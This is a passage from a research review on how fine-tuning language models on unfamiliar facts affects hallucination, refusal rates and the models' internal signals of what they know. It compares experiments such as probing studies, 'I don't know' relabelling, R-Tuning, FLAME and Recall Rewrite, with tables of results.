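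Learning a single text can have a similar effect. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model that learned one passage containing the color word "vermilion". The model then used the word for human skin, polluted water and sand, in place of answers it had given with high certainty. The word's probability before training predicted how far it would spread.

The damage depends on a question's wording as well as its subject. After Dang and colleagues trained a model on a reasoning task about unfamiliar people, its answers to short questions about real people and places suffered more than its answers to other reasoning tasks about invented people. Similarity of subject alone can't explain this, because the invented people were more like those in the training task. But the short questions shared about 72% of their words with the training tasks, compared with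 about 60% for the other reasoning tasks.

Kaplan and colleagues held the question fixed and found that the damage depended on the names, while Dang and colleagues found that it also depended on the wording. Both results make sense if the model looks up an answer using the name and the question together. If so, training on one kind of fact could easily have damaged another in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, where all the questions were short and similarly built. Their model's worse performance on unrelated facts is therefore not strong evidence of a general habit of unfounded assertion, although it is consistent with one.

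Some wrong answers come directly from the training file. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 500 unknown facts and 500 known ones. It completely lost 802 facts it had known reliably, and for 23% of them it gave an answer from the unknown training facts instead. After training on only ten unknown facts, it lost 409, and about 29% of the replacements were answers it had begun to overuse. It gave one of these, the French town of Alençon, 9,393 times.

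### Questions the model never could answer

All these losses concern facts the model already knew. Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the base model could answer, so their scores would be the same for a model that invents a country for every unfamiliar town and one that answers that it doesn't know. Self-distillation doesn't specifically train the model to abstain either, because the saved copy used as the teacher learned the question format only from examples that end in an answer.

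The LoRA experiments come closer to measuring this readiness, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already learned to decline some questions. Before the new training, it declined 3,189 times on a test of about 21,000 questions:

| Training facts | Times the model declined | Facts that went from reliably known to unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,189 | – |
| 1 unknown | 758 | 5 |
| 1 unknown and 10 known | 0 | 153 |
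| 10 unknown | 0 | 409 |

After training on one unknown fact, the model declined to answer 2,431 fewer times but completely lost only five facts it had known reliably. Interference with similar facts is unlikely to have caused such a broad change in how often it answered.

However, the drop in refusals may have had nothing to do with the fact being unknown. Adding ten known facts to the single unknown one eliminated the remaining refusals, just as training on ten unknown facts did. The model may have learned to give short, direct answers to this kind of prompt. The experiment had no run with known facts alone, which would have tested this explanation. If one known fact reduced refusals as much as one unknown fact, the cause would be training on direct answers, whether or not the model already knew them.

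## Whether the model still registers what it does not know

After training on as few as ten facts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stopped declining questions altogether. If it learned only a new way of answering, as the misreporting account holds, it should still contain the information that used to make it decline. Researchers have looked for this information by reading a model's activations and by asking the model whether it can answer, and the two methods have given different results.

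### A signal for unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found an internal signal of whether the model knows a name in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They tested the base model on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Some directions were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one responded to Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and another to the nonexistent "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

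These directions also affected whether the chat version of the model declined to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction to the activations of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they changed the model's parameters so that no layer could write to that direction, it declined far less often. Adding the known-name direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly. In one case, though, it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player the model had declined to discuss without the change. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

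Because the directions came from the base model, they existed before the model learned to decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that chat fine-tuning repurposed an existing signal. If so, later fine-tuning might stop the signal from affecting the reply without destroying it, as the misreporting account requires. Ferrando and colleagues did not test this by training the chat model further.

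Even without further training, the signal and the reply were only loosely linked. Among questions that the chat model Gemma 2B answered, one direction predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.73, so the model gave wrong answers even though it had some information about which ones would be wrong.

The unknown-name direction also reduced the model's attention to names, even known ones. Dang and colleagues saw attention to names fall after training on unfamiliar people. Such training might make a model process every name as if it were unfamiliar, which would mean the signal itself had changed, but neither group tested this.

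### Honesty that returns quickly

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. They measured its honesty on FalseQA, a test that includes questions with false premises. Such a question might ask when Napoleon visited the Moon. After the HotpotQA training, the model was much less likely to admit that it could not answer. They then trained it on a mixture of answers and "I don't know" replies, matched to what it knew, and its honesty score rebounded sharply within 60 gradient updates.

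Shi and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model separated FalseQA's answerable and unanswerable questions well at every layer. Probes trained before the HotpotQA training also kept a high AUROC when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model. These older probes are better evidence because they work only if the information is still in the same place, whereas a new probe could find some other cue. The result was similar whether the researchers used LoRA or updated all the parameters.

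Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damages self-expression and leaves self-knowledge intact, so a repair should need only small changes. Their own repair restores selected neurons to the values they had before the HotpotQA training. They estimate how much each neuron matters for honesty and for the HotpotQA task, and rank the neurons by

priority = s_honesty × log(s_honesty ÷ s_task)

where each s is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that neuron's parameters. A neuron ranks highly if it matters a lot for honesty and much less for the task. They restore high-ranking neurons in the layers that fine-tuning changed most, about 20% of the parameters. Finally, they adjust the restored neurons to work with the rest of the network, so that its activations on honesty examples resemble those of the earlier model. The procedure uses 128 examples of each kind.

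The table shows averages over five honesty tests. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. The refusal gap is the percentage of unanswerable questions the model declines minus the percentage of answerable questions it declines.

| Model | F1 | Refusal gap | HotpotQA accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After HotpotQA training | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7 |
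| Then trained with "I don't know" answers | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.1 |
| Chosen neurons restored and adjusted | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3 |
| Random neurons restored and adjusted | 65.4 | 36.3 | 29.6 |
| Chosen neurons restored, no adjustment | 66.0 | 33.1 | 30.4 |
| Random neurons restored, no adjustment | 54.2 | 23.0 | 29.7 |

Fast recovery supports the misreporting account only if the model becomes more selective about which questions it declines, and training with "I don't know" answers did little to improve that. F1 rose by almost 19 points, but the refusal gap widened by only about 2. On FalseQA itself, F1 rose from 56.5 to 68.6 while the gap narrowed from 23.3 to 20.9 points. The model mostly declined more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines everything gets an F1 of about 67. One comparison method scored about 67 on three tests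 with a refusal gap of only 1 to 7 points.

Restoring neurons widened the refusal gap by 11.5 points, so it made the model more selective. But restoring and adjusting random neurons produced almost two-thirds of the gain in F1 and nearly half the gain in the refusal gap, so much of the benefit did not depend on finding the right ones. The repair also can't show whether the training had damaged self-knowledge or self-expression, because putting back old parameter values could restore either.

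The probes avoid that problem, but questions with false premises are unanswerable in an unusual way. The question about Napoleon is odd on its face, and a model could recognize that without registering any gap in its own knowledge. The wording of "Where is Benedict located?", by contrast, doesn't indicate whether a particular model can answer it. A probe that still works on FalseQA after fine-tuning may therefore show only that the model still recognizes nonsensical questions.

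### Asking the model whether it can answer

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, used ordinary trivia and put the question to the model itself. Before it answered, they asked it, "Can you answer this question correctly?" They scored its judgment by the probabilities of the two possible replies:

J = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

Here AUROC is the chance that J is higher for a question the model gets right than for one it gets wrong.

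After five epochs of training on the correct answers to 5,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on those questions rose from 68.0% to 87.4%. On 1,000 other TriviaQA questions, its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 54.6%. The AUROC of its judgments about whether it could answer these new questions fell from 0.688 to 0.519, close to chance, because it now judged that it could answer almost all of them.

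Other signs of uncertainty also stopped working. The probability the model assigned to its own answer became worse at separating right from wrong answers, with its AUROC falling from 0.730 to 0.541. Measures based on whether repeated answers agreed scored between 0.526 and 0.567 after the training. None of these measures depends on the model describing its own knowledge, so a fault in self-description alone cannot explain the result. But five epochs of training to make one answer as probable as possible could have made the model's probabilities uninformative without affecting what its earlier layers register.

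The main run was also an extreme case. Fu and colleagues repeated the ordinary training three times with larger batches, and the AUROC fell only to between 0.619 and 0.635, with accuracy at about 52%. In a separate comparison of seven models, most of the declines were small:

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after knowledge training (%) | AUROC before | AUROC after knowledge training | AUROC after added judgment training |
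| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 | 22 | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35 | 41 | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39 | 51 | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 60 | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66 | 72 | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 72 | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74 | 76 | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Knowledge training lowered the AUROC of six models, but only Qwen2.5-3B's fell by more than 0.05. The AUROC of the two smallest models had little room to fall because their judgments were close to chance before training.

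The models did not all become more overconfident. Qwen2.5-32B judged that it could answer 73% of the questions it got wrong, up from 62%. For Qwen2.5-7B, this figure fell from 51% to 36%, and the model more often denied being able to answer questions that it got right. If training on correct answers simply taught models to claim knowledge, all seven should have become more overconfident, as the 32B model did. The training files contained answers but no statements about ability, so a model could still learn to answer every question without learning to claim that it can.

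The last column of the table shows the results after Fu and colleagues further trained each model to judge whether its answers were correct. All seven AUROCs rose above their original values, and the models kept most of their gains in accuracy. The fine-tuned models must therefore still have contained information that distinguished questions they could answer from those they couldn't. That favors the misreporting account. However, the models may have learned to use a crude cue, such as how obscure a question looks, as they could have in Kang's abstention experiment on TriviaQA. The training also failed on two older models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, whose judgments stayed at chance throughout.

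Knowledge training did less harm when Fu and colleagues sampled the model's own replies, replaced only the wrong answers in them, and trained the model on just the answer words. Accuracy on new questions rose slightly to 67.9%, but AUROC still fell from 0.688 to 0.603. A model can therefore become worse at judging what it knows without becoming less accurate. Adding judgment training, with labels taken from several stages of the knowledge training, raised AUROC to 0.770.

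### Why a probe and a question can disagree

Shi's probes read activations, and Fu's question tests whether the information in them affects a yes-or-no reply. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models can answer questions about their knowledge through separate circuits, without examining their own activations. Ferrando and colleagues found only a weak connection between the signal for unfamiliar names and the model's statements about its knowledge. Adding the unknown-name direction strongly affected whether Gemma 2 2B declined to answer. But when they asked the model if it was sure it knew the name, adding either the known-name or the unknown-name direction changed its reply only slightly, and it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names.

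The two kinds of information also seem to appear at different depths in the network. Ferrando's directions separated known from unknown names best in the middle layers. Fu and colleagues traced the yes-or-no judgment by corrupting the name in a question and restoring the original activations one layer at a time. The judgment recovered most when they restored activations about two-thirds of the way through the network. Fine-tuning could therefore leave the earlier signal intact but disrupt the later step that turns it into a judgment.

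A probe has another advantage over the question because researchers train it on labeled examples. Fu's models had no comparable training until the judgment training, after which their AUROCs were between 0.73 and 0.84. The two sets of results are therefore more compatible than they look, because both groups found usable information in a fine-tuned model once they had trained something to extract it.

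The choice of test questions explains less than one might expect. FalseQA labels a question unanswerable because of its content, so the label is the same for every model and does not change with training, whereas Fu's labels depend on what the model gets right. But Fu and colleagues also tested Qwen on SelfAware, which includes unanswerable questions and which Shi and colleagues used to measure honesty. There too, the AUROC of Qwen's judgment fell after ordinary training on TriviaQA, from 0.768 to 0.569.

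The changing labels matter in another way. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model forget some answers, but its judgment still reflects what it used to know. Its AUROC will fall even if the judgment has not changed at all, because some questions it rates as answerable now get wrong answers. In Fu's main run, the share of wrong answers on new questions rose from 32.8% to 45.4%. If the model gained no new correct answers, and its judgment had rated the forgotten ones as highly as those it kept, the AUROC should have been

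(0.328 × 0.688 + 0.126 × 0.5) ÷ 0.454 ≈ 0.636

The calculation uses 0.5 because an unchanged judgment could not tell forgotten answers from remembered ones. An outdated judgment would therefore explain about 0.05 of the fall to 0.519, or nearly a third. For the three repeat runs, the same calculation gives 0.629, and the measured average was 0.627. The close match may be partly luck, since training probably added some correct answers and removed more than the net figures show. Still, the repeat runs can be explained without any damage to the model's self-knowledge beyond its failure to keep up with forgetting.

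Fu and colleagues tested what happens when a model's judgment of which questions it can answer becomes outdated. They trained the model on three batches of TriviaQA questions in turn. After the first batch, they trained added parameters to make the judgment, then kept these fixed while the model's knowledge changed. The AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754, and the share of wrongly answered questions that the model judged it could answer rose from 46% to 75%. When they instead retrained the added parameters after each batch, the AUROC stayed near 0.80 and this share fell to about 20%.

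AUROC reflected little of this change because it measures only how questions rank against each other. If every score moves toward "yes", the ranking stays the same, but a fixed cutoff lets through many more errors. Shi's older probes could likewise still rank questions well after fine-tuning, even if a cutoff that once made the model decline no longer did. Such a shift would make a model answer more often without removing any information, and a little further training could correct it.

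### Training facts sorted into known and unknown

Neither experiment isolates the effect of unknown facts. Shi and colleagues did not check which HotpotQA answers the model already knew. Qwen2.5-7B could already answer 68% of Fu's training questions, and no comparison run left out the rest. Training on short answers of any kind might have had the same effect on the models' judgments.

*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which shares several researchers with the HotpotQA experiment, did sort facts into known and unknown, using a version of the SliCK test. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B on six equal-sized mixtures of known and unknown multiple-choice science questions. Training on known questions made the model overconfident. Its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence, measured by the probability of its chosen answer, kept rising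 until it averaged above 85% for both right and wrong answers. When all the training questions were unknown, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 after training on known questions.

If unknown facts were the cause of the damage to self-knowledge, one would expect the opposite result. Wang and colleagues explain the result by the speed of learning. A model soon gives the right answer to questions whose answers it already knows, and after that it can lower its loss only by becoming more confident. The same process might have contributed to the collapse in Fu's main run, where most of the training questions were familiar and training lasted five epochs.

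Their result may not carry over to questions like the one about Benedict. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so a model that got it wrong before training may be able to work it out afterward, but nobody can work out a town's county from its name. If the correct options are evenly spread, a model guessing blindly on a multiple-choice test does best by giving each option equal probability, which shows up as low confidence. In a free answer, the model has to name a place. Wang and colleagues also measured the probability of an answer, and did not probe activations or ask the model what it knew.

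In one of their smaller experiments, Fu and colleagues inserted 200 facts into a Qwen model with MEMIT, a method that edits parameters directly instead of training on examples. The model knew 3.5% of these facts before the edit and answered 64% correctly after it. The AUROC of its judgment fell from 0.594 to 0.553 on the edited facts, but only from 0.726 to 0.709 on 1,000 other trivia questions. Adding a small number of unknown facts therefore did little general harm to its judgment, at least without fine-tuning.

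A better test would be to fine-tune models on datasets with different shares of unknown facts, then use both probes and direct questions on the same ordinary trivia. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) built suitable models for another purpose in *MoRFI*. They repeated the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, using seven mixtures that ranged from no unknown facts to only unknown facts. They searched for directions in the activations that grew steadily stronger or weaker as the share of unknown facts rose.

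Steering the models along a single direction recovered some of the lost answers. Llama's accuracy was 17.8% after training only on unknown facts and 33.3% after training only on known ones. Steering the model trained on unknown facts along its best direction raised its accuracy to 23.8%. Across the three models, the version trained on known facts could also give between 72% and 87% of the recovered answers. Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that part of the loss comes from disrupted access to facts the model still stores, though they do not claim to have found the mechanism of forgetting.

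Self-knowledge is harder to test if fine-tuning disrupts access to stored facts. Suppose the fine-tuned model still stores the fact that Ernest Holmes founded Science of Mind but can no longer retrieve it. A probe trained before fine-tuning might classify the question as familiar, which would be correct if familiar means that the fact is stored but wrong if it means that the model can answer. Counting this as a failure of self-knowledge would mistake a recall problem for a problem with the signal that the probe reads.

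### Errors that look like recall

A signal that survives fine-tuning may still not separate true answers from false ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is drawing on stored information about the subject. For instance, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because he is strongly associated with the city. The activations for this error should resemble those for recalling a true fact.

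To test this, they gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts, and it completed 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, because the answer depended heavily on the name. They classed 1,406 errors as associated and the other 7,381, where the name had less influence, as unassociated.

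Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers, and compared them with two simpler measures:

| Measure | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the last word's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the name's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

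Probes detected unassociated errors reliably but did much worse on associated ones. We would expect some difference in the model's activations, since Cheang and colleagues defined the two groups by its attention to the name. They got further support by corrupting the activations at the name or at the last word. Either intervention changed the model's predictions about as much for associated errors as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated errors.

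The last row of the table shows that popularity, measured by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did, without using the model's activations. A probe with a high AUROC might therefore be measuring little more than how famous the subject is. Fine-tuning on a few thousand facts would hardly change that signal, so such a probe would keep working even if the model no longer registered which facts it could still recall.

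The difference between associated and unassociated errors also limits how well a model can learn when to decline. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but also 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When they trained it to decline questions that had led to associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

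If the model invents a county for a town it has never been able to place, the error should usually be unassociated, so a surviving signal could help prevent it. In the least popular group of subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 14% of answers were associated errors. The signal is therefore most useful for obscure subjects and would miss many false statements about famous ones.

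Fu and colleagues saw a similar weakness in the model they had trained to judge its own knowledge. On 1,149 questions that it had answered wrongly 16 times out of 16, J averaged 0.41 when the wrong answers varied widely and 0.81 when the model nearly always gave the same one. On a larger set of questions, adding a short text of related but incorrect sentences before each question raised the average J from 0.60 to 0.77, while accuracy fell slightly, from 40.8% to 39.7%.

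Fine-tuning could create errors that the signal misses. If interference from new facts leads a model to associate Milan with Greece, the model may recall "Greece" in the same way it once recalled "Italy", and a probe for recall would find little sign of the error. Errors that arise because the model attends less to names should be easier to catch. Blocking attention from the name, as Cheang and colleagues did, could help distinguish the two kinds of error in a fine-tuned model. The wrong answer about Milan should change a great deal if it comes from a false association, and much less if the model is guessing from the wording of the question.

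## Replacing training answers the model does not know

Self-distillation, frozen layers and restored neurons all leave the training answers unchanged. A developer can instead rewrite the answers and train in the usual way. If training on confident answers to unfamiliar questions teaches a model to guess, it should guess less when those answers are replaced with "I don't know" or rewritten to leave out what the model does not know.

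### Training the model to say "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues took the training file in which half the facts were Unknown to PaLM 2-S and changed the answers for that half to "I don't know". At early stopping, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. But the model now answered only 58.7% of the test questions, where before it had answered all of them. It therefore got 0.618 × 58.7, or about 36.3%, of all the questions right, and about 22.4% wrong. The same calculation for both stages gives these percentages of all test questions:

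| Training answers for Unknown facts | When tested | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| Correct answer | Convergence | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Convergence | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At early stopping, the change removed about 35 wrong answers and about 7 right ones per 100 questions. Declining 41.3% of the questions at random would have removed about 18 right answers, so the model was fairly good at declining questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

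Accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8% at convergence, and Gekhman and colleagues conclude that relabeling reduces the harm from long training. Some harm remained, since the share of all questions answered correctly fell by 1.9 points between the two stages, compared with 4.2 points under standard training.

Deleting the Unknown questions left accuracy at early stopping almost unchanged, at about 43%. Without examples of declining to answer, the model presumably answered every question and got more than half wrong. Unknown answers therefore can't be the only reason a model guesses, because answers to known questions also train it to reply every time. Gekhman and colleagues note as a drawback that deletion removes questions useful for teaching a model to express uncertainty.

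However, relabeling changes two things at once. It stops rewarding a confident answer about Benedict, and it removes the need for the model to store where Benedict is. We would therefore expect the model to lose fewer answers whether the damage came from a habit of guessing or from interference.

### Keeping the answer and adding a warning

Relabeling predates this experiment. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. Their main method kept the correct answer in the training file and added "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it had not. In a variant, they replaced the training answers to questions the model had got wrong with phrases such as "It is not known". *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning as broadly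 adopted and uses the name for the variant that replaces answers.

Replacement can reduce right answers as well as wrong ones. With LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, it cut wrong answers from 36.3% of all questions under standard fine-tuning to 6.2%. But right answers fell from 63.7% to 37.9%, close to the base model's 37.8%. Standard fine-tuning had taught the model to answer many new questions of a kind it had previously failed, either by helping it recall stored facts or by teaching it which answers are common. One failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, and replacement taught this model to decline questions it could have learned to answer.

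In the same experiment, the base model answered 37.8% of all the questions correctly, but 72.2% of those that the retrained model chose to answer. The retrained model answered 86.0% of that subset correctly. About 34 of the 48 points between 37.8% and 86.0% therefore came from leaving out harder questions.

The main method comes closer to testing misreporting directly, because it keeps every new fact in the file and changes only the confidence attached to it. Zhang and colleagues scored the results by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The method beat standard fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, though several differences were under a point. LLaMA-13B's score on MMLU rose from 51.9 to 68.9 on subjects that appeared in training, while LLaMA-7B's score on new ParaRel topics fell from 78.1 to 74.6. A model can apparently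 learn an unfamiliar answer and a warning about it together. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the warnings protected facts the model already knew.

### The cost on other questions

A model that learns to decline on one dataset may decline too much on another. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on TriviaQA, once with correct answers and once with "Unknow" in place of the answers it did not know. They then tested both versions on TriviaQA and two other datasets. The first two columns of results cover questions that the original model had answered correctly. The last two cover the rest, where a reply counts as acceptable if it admits ignorance or happens to be right:

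| Test questions | Known, still right after standard training (%) | Known, still right after relabeling (%) | Others, acceptable after standard training (%) | Others, acceptable after relabeling (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 93.9 | 80.8 | 6.2 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 88.6 | 45.5 | 3.1 | 87.6 |
| PopQA | 93.5 | 62.8 | 1.9 | 83.6 |

On Natural Questions, the relabeled model gave fewer than half of the answers the original model knew. The original model could answer only 16.6% of these questions, compared with 45.2% on TriviaQA. The relabeled model may have learned to decline questions that look hard, which would be right most of the time on Natural Questions but would also withhold many answers it knew.

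Chen and colleagues also trained a version on the model's own probabilities instead of the correct answers. They updated only the attention layers, to avoid changing the facts the model had stored. This version also learned to decline, and on Natural Questions it gave an acceptable reply to 84.2% of the questions the original model had got wrong, while still answering 56.0% of those the original had got right. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only these layers stored almost no new facts, so a model can apparently learn when to decline without much change to what it knows.

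### Training on the model's own words

Replacing a whole biography with "I don't know" is a poor choice when the model knows most of the details. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead had the model write its own training answers, assuming it would mostly use facts it already knew.

Lin and colleagues had the base model Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, first from memory and then with access to retrieved documents. Retrieval raised the share of true claims from 39.1% to 55.4%, but training on these more accurate biographies produced a less accurate model. On 183 new people, 35.7% of its claims were true, compared with 37.9% after training on the biographies written from memory. It made about two more false claims per biography and almost the same number of true ones. The difference is small, and Lin and colleagues did not check which of the retrieved facts were new to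 the model, but its direction is hard to explain if only the truth of the training answers matters.

The full method, FLAME, first has a model pick out the instructions that call for facts. The base model writes the answers to these, guided by a few human examples, and the other instructions keep their human answers. With Llama 2 70B, this gave the average biography 27% fewer false claims (19.5, down from 26.8) and 6% fewer true ones (19.9, down from 21.1). The model's replies to general instructions were about as good as before.

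FLAME does not correct the base model's own mistakes. When Llama 2 70B was prompted with a few examples to write biographies, without fine-tuning, nearly half its claims were false. Some of the answers it wrote for its own training were presumably false too, so FLAME may work less well with a model that knows less.

### Cutting claims out of human answers

Another approach keeps the human answer but deletes the parts the model does not know. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) split each answer into claims and removed those to which the model gave a low probability. This made the trained model more truthful but less helpful. Keeping the doubtful claims and listing them at the end of the answer instead did not change the accuracy of the model's answers. Accuracy does not measure whether the list cures misreporting,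 though, because a false claim that comes with a warning is still false even if it no longer conveys unearned confidence.

A claim can have a low probability because of its wording, even if the model knows the fact. Becker and colleagues therefore test each claim with questions. In their method, Recall Rewrite, GPT-5 mini splits a human answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires knowledge. The base model answers each question twice. The claim counts as known if

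(number of questions with at least one answer that supports it) ≥ 2, and

(number of questions with at least one answer that contradicts it) ≤ 2

GPT-5 mini then rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

They applied this to 3,467 conversation openings from OpenAssistant, a public collection of instructions with human replies, using the base model Qwen 3 4B. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed. One that failed was the true statement that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The model answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The rewritten reply still explains what dark matter is but leaves out the figure.

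The test also makes mistakes. It removed a claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 because answers to three of the questions named the wrong city, although nine of the ten answers gave the right year. GPT-5 mini turned 302 replies into refusals, including seven from which it had removed no claims, such as a reply to a logic puzzle.

### Better scores and fewer answers

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on each kind of data and had it write about 500 people with Wikipedia pages, and about 500 varied subjects from a test called WildHalu. Their comparison includes a method of their own, Evidence Rewrite, which has the base model write the answers, as FLAME does, but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. The table counts a claim as true if an automatic fact-checker found support for it:

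| Training answers | People declined | True claims | Claims that were true (%) | FActScore | WildHalu subjects declined | WildHalu claims that were true (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 2 | 76.6 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 6 | 73.0 |
| Human, low-probability claims cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 | 43.1 | 0 | 81.2 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3 | 39.9 | 1 | 80.1 |
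| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 | 76.4 | 55 | 84.2 |

FLAME did not help this much smaller model, but Evidence Rewrite did, which suggests that false claims in the self-written answers were part of the problem.

Recall Rewrite's FActScore on people is 76.4. FActScore is the average percentage of true claims per person, and a refusal counts as 100% true, so Recall Rewrite's 252 refusals raise its score. Excluding them leaves 13,000 of the 38,200 total points for the other 248 people, an average of about 52%. The same correction gives about 34% for standard training. The number of true claims fell by half, from 5,061 to 2,561, while false claims fell much further, from roughly 9,000 to 2,000.

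Some of the rise from 34% to 52% comes from a change in which people the model wrote about. Becker and colleagues also compared the two models on the 248 people both wrote about. Standard training gave an average of 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims (about 49% true), while Recall Rewrite gave 10.3 true and 8.0 false (about 56% true). Across all the people the standard model wrote about, only 36% of its claims were true. Selection therefore explains about 12 of the 20 points between 36% and 56%, and better answers about the same people explain the other 8.

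The Recall Rewrite model's refusals were well targeted. It alone declined to discuss 248 people, and for 224 of them, fewer than 40% of the standard model's claims were true. One of the 224 was Maja Jager, a Danish archer whom the standard model described as a Swedish singer. The refusals were less accurate on WildHalu, where the Recall Rewrite model declined to discuss the drug Lovenox even though all 21 of the standard model's claims about it were true.

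Deleting low-probability claims from the training answers, as Wu and colleagues proposed, gives clearer evidence that changing the answers can reduce false claims without increasing refusals. A model trained this way declined to answer about only three people and made almost as many true claims as the standard model, but it made about a third fewer false claims, roughly 6,100 compared with 9,000. It may have learned to leave out doubtful details, or it may have kept facts that standard training damaged.

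### Varying only the share of known claims

The methods in the table produce training files that differ in many ways, including length and the number of refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment. They made three versions of one file, each with the same prompts, 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. Among the claims that required knowledge, the ordinary answers contained only known ones, equal numbers of known and unknown ones, or only unknown ones. The results on the 500 people were:

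| Known claims in the training answers (%) | People declined | True claims | Claims that were true (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 |
| 50 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 |

Wee and Baghdadi's experiment lacked this control. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet one declined to answer about 214 people and the others about almost none, so the rarity of refusals can't explain the difference. Something about the unknown claims in the ordinary answers stopped the model from applying the refusals to new people.

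A likely reason is that the unknown claims made the refusals harder to learn from. In the first file, the model could usually produce the ordinary answers from what it knew, so not knowing an answer was a useful sign that it should refuse. In the other two files, many ordinary answers also went beyond its knowledge, which made that sign much less reliable. The same thing happened when Kang and colleagues assigned "I don't know" to questions at random. On two sets of questions that mention invented things, the models trained on unknown claims also refused less selectively than the standard model, and a larger share of their refusals went to questions that had answers.

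Accuracy does not fall steadily with the share of known claims, though. Reducing the share from 100% to 50% lowered accuracy by about 12 points, while reducing it from 50% to 0% lowered it by almost nothing. Standard training, with about 79% known claims, resulted in lower accuracy than training on unknown claims alone (36.0% against 39.1%). That comparison is loose because the standard file had longer answers, more prompts and none of the added refusals, but those features evidently matter too. Answer length also varied in the controlled experiment, from an average of 16.5 claims in the first file to 12.6 in the last. Becker and colleagues ran that experiment on only one model.

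### Whether the habit or the new facts did the damage

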